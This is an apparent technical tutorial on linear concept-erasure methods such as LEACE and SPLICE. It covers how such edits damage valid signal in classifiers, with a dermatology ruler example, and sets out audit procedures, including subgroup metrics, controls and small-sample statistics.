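Most real concepts are harder to edit than the length of a synthetic sentence. For these, Kumar and colleagues propose a *spuriousness score*, |1 − *A*/*A**|, where *A* is the classifier's accuracy on examples that go against the usual association and *A** is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. If *A* is 60% and *A** is 80%, the score is 0.25.

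In these experiments, deleting a concept reduced accuracy even in networks that were not using it. This also undermines a common way of interpreting networks, in which some researchers delete a concept and take a fall in accuracy as evidence that the network was using it.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a network trained adversarially to remove a concept can keep some of the concept's features, and gain a wider margin on its main task, without making the adversary more accurate. On the contradiction task, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero, and it also made a clean classifier start to use the concept. On the other three datasets, it did not significantly reduce the score.

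The theorems assume fixed activations with neatly separated features, which real networks rarely have, but the experiments do not depend on that assumption. The experiments' main limitation is that they keep the final layer fixed, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a mismatch between the edited activations and a layer trained on the originals. Retraining that layer could repair the mismatch.

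### LEACE: the smallest edit that hides a concept

Linear guardedness does not require training a probe. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Equivalently, every unit has zero *covariance* with the concept, where covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

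This result means that a projection has to delete the direction of the mean difference, including its tilt. If an engineer deletes only the true artifact direction, (0, 1), *m* still averages 0.8 with a ruler and −0.8 without one, so a linear classifier can guess whether a ruler is present correctly 90% of the time. Guardedness requires removing this difference too, even though it comes from the lesions.

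The projection still has some freedom in how far it moves each image along the deleted direction. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the average squared change as small as possible. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *c* · [*c*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)] / [*c*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *c*],

where *x* is the activation, *μ* is the average activation, *c* lists each unit's covariance with the concept, and Σ is the matrix of covariances between units. The vector *c* points along the mean difference. Leaving out Σ⁻¹ gives the ordinary orthogonal deletion. Including it lets the formula take account of the fact that *m* and *a* vary together.

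In the two-feature example, *c* is (0.8, 1) and the fraction equals *a*, so LEACE subtracts *a* times (0.8, 1). A malignant lesion with a ruler moves from (1, 1) to (0.2, 0), and one without a ruler moves from (1, −1) to (1.8, 0). The average squared change is 1.64, against 1.78 for the orthogonal deletion. LEACE changes the activations least overall, but its formula doesn't use the label, and it still removes four fifths of *m* from the most common images.

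The reduction in damage can be much larger in a real network. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, an orthogonal method that also guarantees guardedness. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions left the error at 0.69. In a single layer of BERT, a smaller model, LEACE hid the parts of speech by removing 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 without fully hiding them.

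Even LEACE's increase is hard to interpret as the value of part-of-speech information alone, because part of speech correlates with other properties of words. Any such property that contributes to the mean differences also loses signal.

### SPLICE: keeping the covariance with the label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition to protect the label. Their method, SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, looks for a projection matrix *P* such that

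*P* Σ*xz* = 0 and *P* Σ*xy* = Σ*xy*.

Here Σ*xz* is the covariance of the activations with the concept, and Σ*xy* is their covariance with the label. The first equation is guardedness. The other keeps the activations' covariance with the label exactly as it was. Among all matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE takes the one that changes the activations least:

*P* = *W*⁺ *V* (*U*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹ *U*ᵀ *W*.

The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. After rescaling, the columns of *U* span every direction at right angles to the concept's covariance. The columns of *V* span the label's covariance and every direction at right angles to both covariances. No solution exists if the two covariances point the same way, because a projection cannot both delete and keep the same direction.

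In the two-feature example, where *m* is the label, the concept's covariance with the features is (0.8, 1) and the label's is (1, 0.8). SPLICE writes each image as a sum of multiples of these two vectors, then drops the multiple of (0.8, 1). The image (1, 1) is about 0.56 times the first vector plus 0.56 times the second, so it becomes (0.56, 0.44). The image (1, −1) is −5 times the first plus 5 times the second, so it becomes (5, 4).

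| Deletion | Malignant, ruler: starts at (1, 1) | Malignant, no ruler: starts at (1, −1) | Linearly guarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True artifact direction, (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | No |
| Mean difference, orthogonal | (0.12, −0.10) | (1.10, −0.88) | Yes |
| LEACE | (0.20, 0) | (1.80, 0) | Yes |
| SPLICE | (0.56, 0.44) | (5, 4) | Yes |

SPLICE keeps more of *m* in the common images than LEACE does, but it preserves the covariance partly by multiplying *m* by five in the rare images. The average squared change rises to 4.56. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method prioritizes preserving the label's covariance over keeping the edit small, which can distort the activations.

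### What is deleted sets the loss

In each of the three guarded rows of the table, *m* is nine times larger without the ruler than with it. The three methods keep the same information, *m* − 0.8*a*, at different scales. A classifier trained afterwards can adjust its weights to compensate for the scale.

Holstege and colleagues prove this in general. Their Theorem 2 applies to two projections that delete the same directions but differ in where they put what remains. If the final linear layer is refitted on each set of activations, with no penalty on large weights and a training loss that has a single best solution, the two refitted models make identical predictions for every input. An invertible linear map connects the two sets of activations, so a linear layer can compute the same things from either set. Only the deleted directions determine how much the deletion damages a refitted linear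 model. Guardedness fixes those directions, so neither LEACE nor SPLICE can reduce that damage.

The choice of method does matter when the final layer stays unchanged, because a fixed layer cannot adjust to a new scale. It also matters when the layer is refitted with a penalty on large weights, because recovering *m* from a value of 0.2 takes a larger weight than recovering it from 0.56.

Holstege and colleagues tested the penalised case on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They trained BERT to recognise professors, then removed gender from its last layer and refitted the classifier. They varied the share of training biographies that fitted the pattern "male professor or female non-professor" from 50% to 90%. In the test data, gender and profession were unrelated, so a model could not gain accuracy by using gender.

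As the association grew, SPLICE began to outperform LEACE and spectral attribute removal in both overall and worst-subgroup accuracy. At 90% agreement, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared size of the label's covariance and spectral attribute removal kept 0.1%, while SPLICE kept all of it by design. (LEACE keeps 8% in the two-feature example, which has the same level of agreement.) When Holstege and colleagues reduced the penalty to almost nothing, the accuracy differences disappeared, as the theorem predicts. SPLICE's advantage therefore comes from making the surviving signal easier for a penalised classifier to use.

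The choice mattered less on the full dataset, which has all 28 professions and a weaker link between profession and gender. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Final layer unchanged | Final layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| Spectral attribute removal | 78.4 | 81.5 |
| LEACE | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| SPLICE | 81.1 | 81.6 |

Refitting recovered almost all of the accuracy that spectral attribute removal had lost, so that loss came from the mismatch with the old layer.

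Retraining the final layer of a language model is seldom practical. Holstege and colleagues tried to stop Llama models from choosing "he" or "she" based on stereotypes about jobs such as plumber and nurse, while keeping the factual gender in words such as "waitress". In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a one-point rise in a word's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. This multiplier fell to 12.1 after LEACE and rose to 24.3 after SPLICE, although both methods reduced the effect of stereotypes by a similar amount. In Llama 3, the multiplier fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLICE. These changes under SPLICE show that preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve the model's behaviour. On a separate test of matching pronouns to professions, SPLICE performed worse as they applied it to more layers.

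### Equal averages despite unequal risk

Guardedness also restricts every linear score a model could compute. A linear score has the form *w*·*x* + *b*, so its average over a group of images is the dot product of *w* and the group's average activation, plus *b*. If the average activation is the same for images with and without a ruler, the average score is also the same for any weights, including weights fitted after the correction.

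In the clinic from the previous section, a score of 1 for every malignant lesion and 0 for every benign one would average 0.30 with a ruler and 0.10 without. No linear score on guarded activations can do this. If the score still rises by 1 on average from benign to malignant lesions within each group, equal averages force it to be 0.20 lower for ruler images than for other images with the same diagnosis. (The Zhao and Gordon bound is the counterpart for yes-or-no predictions.)

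*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general conflict: when an artifact and a label are associated, a linear score on guarded activations cannot both distinguish the label's classes and have the same average with and without the artifact within each class. If the artifact is a ruler, for example, a linear score that distinguishes diagnoses must, on average, score lesions with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether a ruler is present.

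He and colleagues measured the damage on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The label was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The researchers wanted to hide the tube for privacy, but chest tubes are also a known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers. The table shows how well a linear classifier ranked images with a pneumothorax above images without one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The last column is for a variant of LEACE described below.

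| Images compared | Original | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with pneumothorax against all without | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax with tube against neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax without tube against neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

After LEACE, the classifier recognised treated pneumothoraces less well than untreated ones, reversing the original pattern. Part of the drop from 0.949 to 0.614 for treated cases is a loss of artifact-dependent accuracy, since the tube had been helping the classifier. The drop from 0.886 to 0.808 is good evidence of collateral loss, because none of the images in that comparison contains a tube, so tubes cannot have helped the classifier rank them.

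Most of the information was still in the activations, but no longer in a linear form. A small nonlinear network scored 0.918 on the original activations and 0.897 after LEACE. The loss therefore mainly affects models with a linear final layer, which is the usual design for a classifier.

Deleting a concept does less damage to another concept when the association between them is weak. He and colleagues repeated the test on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four networks. They looked at the part of the loss that came from comparing images with and without the concept. This part lowered the linear classifier's score by 0.011 to 0.014 over all pairs, and by 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. They could predict this part closely from measurements made before the erasure.

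### Giving up guardedness

If guardedness forces the loss, a correction can avoid it only by leaving the artifact detectable to the extent that the label predicts it. The method of He and colleagues does this by equalising average activations separately for images with the diagnosis label and images without it. Within each group, the average becomes the same with and without a tube, but the two groups can still differ from each other.

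In the two-feature example, *m* is constant within each class, malignant or benign. The mean difference between images with and without a ruler in the same class therefore points along (0, 1), the true artifact direction. Deleting this direction by the same least-squares rule leaves *m* at 1 in both malignant images. On the X-rays, computing the direction within each class recovered about three quarters of what the linear classifier had lost. On the celebrity photographs, it helped only where the association was strong, and the improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

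An earlier method, from *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024), estimates the label's direction together with the artifact's. It trains two logistic regressions at once, one for each, and requires their weight vectors to be at right angles. Each concept can occupy several directions, so the algorithm works in rounds. It first sets aside directions that predict the label until it finds no more, then looks for an artifact direction in what remains. It accepts that direction only if the direction predicts the artifact better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the label. The algorithm then deletes the direction and starts another round.

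In the two-feature example, the joint fit can assign the direction (1, 0) to the lesion and (0, 1) to the ruler, so deleting the ruler's direction leaves *m* unchanged. A probe could still predict the ruler from *m* with 90% accuracy, so the correction fails the standard of guardedness even though it removed the artifact and nothing else.

Holstege and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds. Bird and background matched in 90% of the training images but were unrelated in the test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

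| Method | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 98.4 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| Nullspace projection | 71.8 | 89.8 | 92.7 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| Joint subspace estimation | 91.9 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 90.4 |

After LEACE and nullspace projection, the models did worst on birds in their usual surroundings. A land background now counted against a landbird, just as the ruler counted against malignancy in *m* − 0.8*a*. An uncorrected model trained on data with no link between bird and background reached 89.7% overall. LEACE scored 11 points lower, so losing the shortcut cannot explain its whole deficit. Joint estimation scored slightly higher than the uncorrected model.

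Holstege and colleagues also tested joint estimation on a BERT model trained to detect contradictions using only sentence pairs without a final "!!". When they removed the concept of those exclamation marks from the model, joint estimation was the only method that did not reduce accuracy.

The weakness of joint estimation is that it assumes the artifact and the label have directions at right angles to each other. When BERT's training data contained the exclamation marks, joint estimation did no better than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training on the correlated data had made the two concepts overlap in BERT's activations. The method also became less reliable as the correlation grew. When the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs and the artifact was the person's sex, accuracy in the worst subgroup fell from 80.9% when hair colour and sex were unrelated in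 the training data to 74.4% when they matched 90% of the time.

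## How to audit what a correction destroyed

An audit compares the original and corrected models on test images that neither has trained on. Each image needs a diagnosis and an artifact label, and the artifact labels usually take manual work. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labeled 3,466 skin images by hand for rulers, ink, patches and four other artifacts. A network trained on such labels scored 0.982 at detecting rulers within one collection (chance is 0.5), but only 0.703 on a second. A team that labels rulers automatically should therefore still check a sample by eye.

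### Scores on clean images

The first step is to run the original and corrected models on the same clean images and score each diagnosis separately, because overall accuracy can hide a collapse. Bareeva and colleagues used P-ClArC to delete the directions for plasters, skin markers and light reflections from networks trained on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images with eight diagnoses. On clean images, the accuracy of one network, EfficientNet-B0, fell from 85.3% to 51.5%, while its F1 score fell from 82.0% to 8.5%.

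The F1 for a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Recall* is the share of the class's images that the model labels correctly, and *precision* is the share of the images it assigns to the class that really belong there. The overall score here appears to be the plain average over classes. If a model labels every image an ordinary mole, and moles make up 51.5% of the test set, its accuracy is 51.5%. For moles, recall is 100% and precision is 51.5%, which gives an F1 of 68%. The other seven classes score zero, so the average is 8.5%. The corrected network's accuracy and average F1 match these figures exactly, so it had probably stopped telling the diagnoses apart.

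Averaging over classes gives rare diagnoses the same weight as common ones, so a few images can change the result. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, studied confidence intervals for 24 medical imaging tasks. Reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, and class-averaged scores needed more cases than pooled ones.

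A drop in performance on images without a ruler is a warning, but it doesn't measure how much valid signal the correction destroyed. A model can use the absence of a ruler as a cue, so some of the drop may come from losing that shortcut.

### Valid concepts before and after

For the concept-level audit, the team lists features that a dermatologist would accept as evidence, such as the pigment network (a mesh of brown lines that is often irregular in melanoma), pale skin and lesion size. For each feature, the team collects images with and without it and takes two measurements.

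One measurement is how well a linear probe can predict the concept from the activations. The team should train one probe on the original activations and a new one on the corrected activations, since an old probe may fail only because the activations have moved. The other is how much the concept affects the output. A simple way to estimate this is to compare the average malignancy scores of images with and without the concept, holding the diagnosis and the presence of a ruler fixed. The results might look like this invented table.

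| Concept | Probe score, original | Probe score, corrected | Effect on output, original | Effect on output, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 0.90 | 0.89 | 12 points | 11 points |
| Pale skin | 0.92 | 0.70 | 4 points | 1 point |
| Lesion size | 0.80 | 0.78 | 9 points | 2 points |

The correction preserved information about the pigment network but removed much of the linear information about pale skin. Lesion size is still in the activations, but it hardly affects the output any more, so retraining the final layer might restore its effect.

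The cosine between the direction to be removed and another direction can suggest where to look for damage before the correction is made. It is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a network trained on ISIC 2019, Bareeva and colleagues found that the directions for the three artifacts were not at right angles to the directions for the diagnoses. Clean images with pale skin or white patches also scored high along the "reflection" direction, so deleting it would change how the network represents pale skin.

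If the projection comes just before a linear final layer, the team can compute its effect on each image exactly. Let *w* be the layer's weights for "malignant", and *v*, *a* and *z* the artifact direction, the activation and the artifact-free average, as in the formula for P-ClArC. The deletion lowers the image's score by

(*w*·*v*) × *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*).

The correction lowers an image's score by *w*·*v*, the weight that the final layer gives to the direction *v*, multiplied by how far the image lies above the average along *v*. If *w*·*v* is 1.5 and images of pale skin lie 0.8 above the average, their scores fall by 1.2, even though none of them contains the artifact.

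A cosine between two concepts doesn't account for the final layer's weights, so it can be a poor guide to damage. The robot experiments in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) show a similar problem with weights instead of activations. The researchers removed a skill from a robot-control model by subtracting the weight change that had produced it. For one set of ten skills, the cosine between these changes averaged 0.011, close to the value of 0 for a right angle. Yet removing some of the skills cut the success rate on others by 50 percentage points or more.

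The cosine is also reliable only if the estimated directions are accurate. Bareeva and colleagues tested their directions by pasting reflections into clean images and measuring how the activations changed. For directions computed from ordinary dataset images, the average cosine with the measured change was 0.47 for a method that amounts to the mean difference and 0.33 for a linear classifier. For a green box in synthetic pictures of birds, the figures were 0.56 and 0.04. A team can run the same test for rulers by pasting them into clean images.

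Correlated concept labels also make the cosine between two concept directions hard to interpret. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that the directions for "beard" and "necktie" overlapped in networks trained on celebrity photographs, because both mostly appear in pictures of men. A large cosine may therefore reflect who was photographed. A small cosine isn't conclusive either, because many different directions can fit the same labels. When the researchers trained them with a penalty on overlap, the directions ended up nearly at right angles and still predicted their concepts almost as well.

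The probe scores have the same weakness. If doctors put rulers beside large lesions, a probe for "large lesion" may succeed partly by detecting rulers, and its score will then fall after the correction even if the model keeps all its information about size. Training and testing the probes only on images without rulers avoids this problem, though the probes can still rely on other correlated concepts, such as the site of the lesion.

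### Each combination of label and artifact

The subgroup audit covers malignant and benign lesions, each with and without a ruler. The malignant subgroups give the model's *sensitivity*, the share of cancers it detects. The benign subgroups give its *specificity*, the share of benign lesions it correctly classifies as benign.

The team should also check *calibration*. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the lesions with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to be malignant. Checking this requires both malignant and benign lesions, so the team computes calibration once for all images with rulers and once for all images without. A projection can shrink or shift the scores enough to spoil calibration while leaving most yes-or-no answers unchanged. The usual measure sorts predictions into bins, and its value depends on how the auditor draws them. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026)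 therefore computes it with bins of equal width and again with bins that hold equal numbers of patients.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, give results for four subgroups of skin images: benign and malignant lesions, each with and without a coloured patch beside them. Almost half of the benign lesions in their data had a patch and none of the malignant ones did, so they pasted patches into some malignant images. To correct the model, they retrained its final layer on a small set with equal numbers from each subgroup. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

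| Subgroup | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| All images | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Overall accuracy fell by less than three points, but specificity on images without patches fell by almost 17. Losing the shortcut can't explain the fall in specificity, because patches were a sign of a benign lesion. A model that stops using them should correctly classify more benign lesions without patches.

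A shift in the model's threshold is a more likely explanation. Benign lesions outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in the original training data, but the retraining set had equal numbers, so the new layer probably labels lesions malignant more readily. Among images without patches, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.3% to 81.8%. The team can avoid mistaking such a shift for damage by setting both models' thresholds to give the same specificity before comparing sensitivity, or by comparing how well the models rank malignant lesions above benign ones.

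The corrected model also did better with a patch than without one on both kinds of lesion. Edited images can introduce a new shortcut, and the new layer may have been able to distinguish pasted patches, which appeared only on malignant lesions, from real ones.

Some researchers use a single *trap set* instead of four subgroups. Bissoto and colleagues built one by strengthening the link between artifacts and diagnosis in the training images and reversing it in the test images, so a model that relies on the artifacts does badly. But accuracy on a trap set is a weighted average of the accuracies in the four subgroups, with most of the weight on the subgroups that are rare in the training images, so a corrected model that treats a ruler as evidence against cancer could score well.

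### Controls

Any change to the activations might lower accuracy, whatever information it removes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a control for this, deleting the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words correctly 94.1% of the time. Deleting part-of-speech information by nullspace projection lowered this to 61.9%, while deleting equally many random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. The part-of-speech directions therefore mattered more to word prediction than random ones.

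In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for three grammatical properties, but for two of them nullspace projection did less harm than its random control. Removing grammatical relations such as "subject of" left accuracy at 8.7%, compared with 4.7% after removing random directions. Both versions used 779 projections on a layer with 768 units, so hardly any information can have survived. LEACE needed 41 directions for the same property and left accuracy at 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for its control.

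A control that deletes as many random directions as the correction deletes can also be too weak. In a layer of 512 units, a random direction carries on average 1/512 of the variation between images, while an artifact direction often carries far more. Deleting one random direction will therefore almost always look harmless. A stricter control moves each image's activations as far as the correction does, but in a random direction.

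*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) describes an experiment on an image generator from which cats had supposedly been erased. The researchers pushed the model's activations in directions meant to bring cats back, and compared the results with random pushes of the same strength. On 40 prompts for trucks, both kinds of push damaged the trucks equally, but only the chosen directions added cats to some pictures. On prompts for dogs, the chosen directions replaced dogs with cats, while random pushes neither removed the dogs nor added cats. Damage to unrelated content therefore depended on how far the activations moved, while damage to related content depended on the direction.

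Testing one random set of directions is not enough. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), a language classifier restricted to as few as three random directions sometimes matched the full model and sometimes did far worse. A team could draw 100 random sets and report the spread of the results.

Retraining the final layer separates destroyed information from a mismatch with the old layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, use a similar step to divide the harm from biased training data between a network's classifier and its earlier layers. Let *O*\* be the original model's accuracy after retraining its final layer, *C* the corrected model's accuracy, and *C*\* its accuracy after the same retraining. Then

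*O*\* − *C* = (*O*\* − *C*\*) + (*C*\* − *C*).

If the three accuracies are 84%, 71% and 81%, the 13-point gap between the first two consists of 3 points of lost linear information and 10 points of mismatch.

Both models need the retraining, since it can help an uncorrected model too. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared ordinary training with a method designed to resist shortcuts, and found that the method's advantage came largely from better weights in the final layer rather than better features. The retraining images should be new to the network and balanced across subgroups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports much better results with held-out images than with reused training images. The penalty on large weights should be close to zero, as the theorem of Holstege and colleagues requires.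 Otherwise, the audit may count a feature as lost when the correction has only shrunk it.

Retraining one linear layer cannot recover all the information that survives a correction. Some may remain in nonlinear form, as it did after LEACE in the chest X-rays. Le and colleagues also found neurons that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one, and no weight on such a neuron can separate the two. The original network may also have discarded a feature such as lesion size before the correction, in which case the correction cannot have destroyed it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer. They improved accuracy in the worst subgroup by training a classifier on features from every layer.

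### Dividing a fall in sensitivity

A team can estimate how much of a fall in detection depended on the artifact by editing it out of the images. In a hypothetical audit, the original model detects 90% of malignant lesions photographed with a ruler, and 76% when the ruler is erased from the same photographs. The corrected model detects 68% with or without the ruler. By this estimate, 14 points of the 22-point fall depended on the ruler.

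The correction lowered sensitivity by 22 points. Of these, 14 depended on the ruler, because the original model also lost them without it. The other 8 are collateral loss, because the original model detected those lesions without a ruler and the corrected model misses them.

A corrected model may still respond to rulers, so the general formula needs four measurements. Let *R* and *E* be the original model's sensitivity with the ruler present and erased, and *r* and *e* the corrected model's. Then

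*R* − *r* = [(*R* − *E*) − (*r* − *e*)] + (*E* − *e*).

The term in square brackets is the change in the ruler's effect, and the last term is the collateral loss. In the example, 22 = (14 − 0) + 8. If the corrected model had instead detected 68% with the ruler and 76% without it, the fall would still be 22 points, but now 22 = (14 + 8) + 0. That correction would have left the detection rate on ruler-free photographs unchanged and turned the ruler into evidence against cancer, so the remedy would be to weaken the correction.

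Erasing the rulers needs its own control, because a clumsy repair could lower sensitivity by itself. Bissoto and colleagues point out that rulers often lie on top of the lesion, which makes them hard to remove. As a control, the team can erase an equally large strip of plain skin from the same photographs. If this lowers the original model's sensitivity by 2 points, about 2 of the 14 points may come from the editing. The 8 points also need a check, because a shifted threshold or a mismatched final layer could account for them.

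### Whether the ruler supplied the scale

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that none of the 14 points reflected valid signal. Erasing the ruler also removes the scale, so some of those points may come from cancers that the model recognised because the ruler showed they were large.

A team can test this by supplying the diameter as a number. The method comes from another control by Elazar and colleagues, who deleted a grammatical property from BERT's activations, gave the correct value back as an extra input and retrained the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the property can account for the loss. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that deletion must have removed something else. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found better recovery after LEACE than after nullspace projection.

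For the ruler, the team adds the diameter in millimetres to the original model's activations and retrains the final layer. It does this once with the true diameters and once with the diameters shuffled between patients. The shuffled version shows what retraining achieves without the diameter information. Both versions should have the same specificity. Suppose these are the results.

| Photographs of malignant lesions | Shuffled diameters | True diameters | Gain |
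|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler erased | 76% | 82% | 6 points |
| Ruler present | 90% | 91% | 1 point |

The bottom row matters because a supplied number may contain more information than the model got from the ruler. BERT, for example, gained 3 to 4 points over its original accuracy when Elazar and colleagues supplied the grammatical properties without deleting anything. In the table, supplying the diameter adds 6 points without the ruler but only 1 with it, which suggests that the ruler was already providing about 5 points' worth of size information. This estimate is rough, partly because a model at 90% has less room to improve.

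On these figures, only 9 of the 22 points depended on the ruler as a sign of suspicion. The other 13 were a loss of legitimate signal, with 8 points lost to collateral damage and 5 because the model could no longer use the ruler for scale. Counting those 5 points assumes that the clinic will photograph lesions with rulers. If it won't, the model would have lost the scale anyway, although the clinic could still measure lesions and enter the diameter.

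The test needs lesion diameters for every patient. If doctors measure only the lesions that worry them, the presence of a measurement is itself a sign of their suspicion, and the test will count this new shortcut as legitimate signal.

### What sixty images can show

Subgroups are often small. Only positive cases count toward sensitivity, as Roy and colleagues point out, so a test set of 1,000 ruler photographs that includes 60 cancers has an effective size of 60. The percentages above then correspond to about 54 detections by the original model, 46 with the ruler erased and 41 by the corrected model.

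A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, and it is unreliable in small groups. If a model detected all 60 cancers in a group, the Wald interval for sensitivity would have zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from 94% to 100%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for sensitivity and specificity. In simulations for another subgroup measure, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that nominal 95% Wald intervals captured the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients and 95.6% with 200.

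The Wilson intervals for the three sensitivities are 80% to 95%, 65% to 86%, and 56% to 79%. The middle interval overlaps both others, but comparing intervals leaves out the fact that all three results come from the same 60 lesions. A paired test uses only the lesions on which two results differ. Suppose that, with the ruler erased, the original model detects 7 cancers that the corrected model misses, and the corrected model detects 2 that the original misses. If the correction had made no difference, each of these 9 disagreements would have been equally likely to favor either model.

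Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-*p* version of this test. In the 9,595 scenarios they checked, its false alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5%, and it needed fewer cases than the traditional exact test. Here, the chance of 2 or fewer out of 9 is 46/512, or 0.090. Doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives 0.180, and subtracting the chance of exactly 2 (36/512) leaves a *p*-value of 0.11. The table gives all three comparisons, with approximate intervals for the differences.

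| Part of the fall | Cancers lost / gained | Difference | 95% interval | Mid-*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fall | 15 / 2 | 21.7 points | 9 to 34 | 0.001 |
| Dependent on the ruler | 9 / 1 | 13.3 points | 4 to 23 | 0.012 |
| Collateral | 7 / 2 | 8.3 points | −1 to 18 | 0.11 |

Sixty images are enough to show that sensitivity fell and that the original model used the ruler. They don't establish any collateral loss, but they don't rule out a loss of 18 points either. If the true loss were 8.3 points and the models disagreed on 15% of lesions, a test on 60 images would detect it less than 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 170 malignant ruler images. With separate images for each model, it would take about 450 per model. The 5 points attributed to scale are worse still, since they correspond to only three lesions. (For small test sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM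 Evals* (2025) provides code for a Bayesian interval that also uses the pairing.)

Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* accounts for this with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests. With four subgroups, the *p*-value for dependence on the ruler would rise from 0.012 to 0.047. But the adjustment makes real damage harder to detect. In an audit for harm, it is safer to set the largest acceptable loss beforehand, say 5 points, and approve the model's correction only if the whole interval for the loss lies below that.

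It also helps to report the smallest difference that the audit could reliably detect in each subgroup. In simulated patient records, Roy and colleagues counted the diseases for which a gap between groups was statistically significant. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest one that the test could detect. Whether an audit finds a gap therefore depends heavily on whether the groups are large enough for the test to detect it.

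### Concepts and subgroups nobody listed

A concept-level audit can miss damage to anything that isn't on its list. If nobody thought of the blue-white haze that covers some melanomas, the model could lose it while every listed concept passes. Roy and colleagues measured a comparable failure. Their audit includes a diagnostic that uses a list of suspect columns in the data to look for the source of a gap between groups. It classified all 144 test cases correctly when given the right columns but identified none of 48 when given the wrong ones, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. The data were synthetic, but a list of visual concepts carries the same risk.

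The test by Kumar and colleagues uses a model that never relied on the shortcut, and it needs no list of concepts to check. The team applies the same correction to a second network, trained only on photographs without rulers. Any accuracy this network loses on such photographs is collateral damage, whichever concept was affected. Because the two networks' activations will differ, the result applies more to the correction method than to the model the clinic will use.

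The team can also search for unlisted subgroups by grouping the clean images that the original model classified correctly and the corrected model misclassifies. A dermatologist might notice that many of these lesions are on the scalp or have the same haze. Because the search selects only the corrected model's failures, it will exaggerate the loss in any group it finds. The team needs new images of that kind to measure the loss accurately.

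## Controlled experiments with known artifacts

Researchers who paste an artifact into images themselves know which images contain it and can show a network the same image with and without it. They also know that the artifact is related to the object only in the way they built in. This makes damage to other features easier to see than in a clinic's archive, where doctors decided which lesions to photograph with a ruler.

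### Suppressing artifacts in every image

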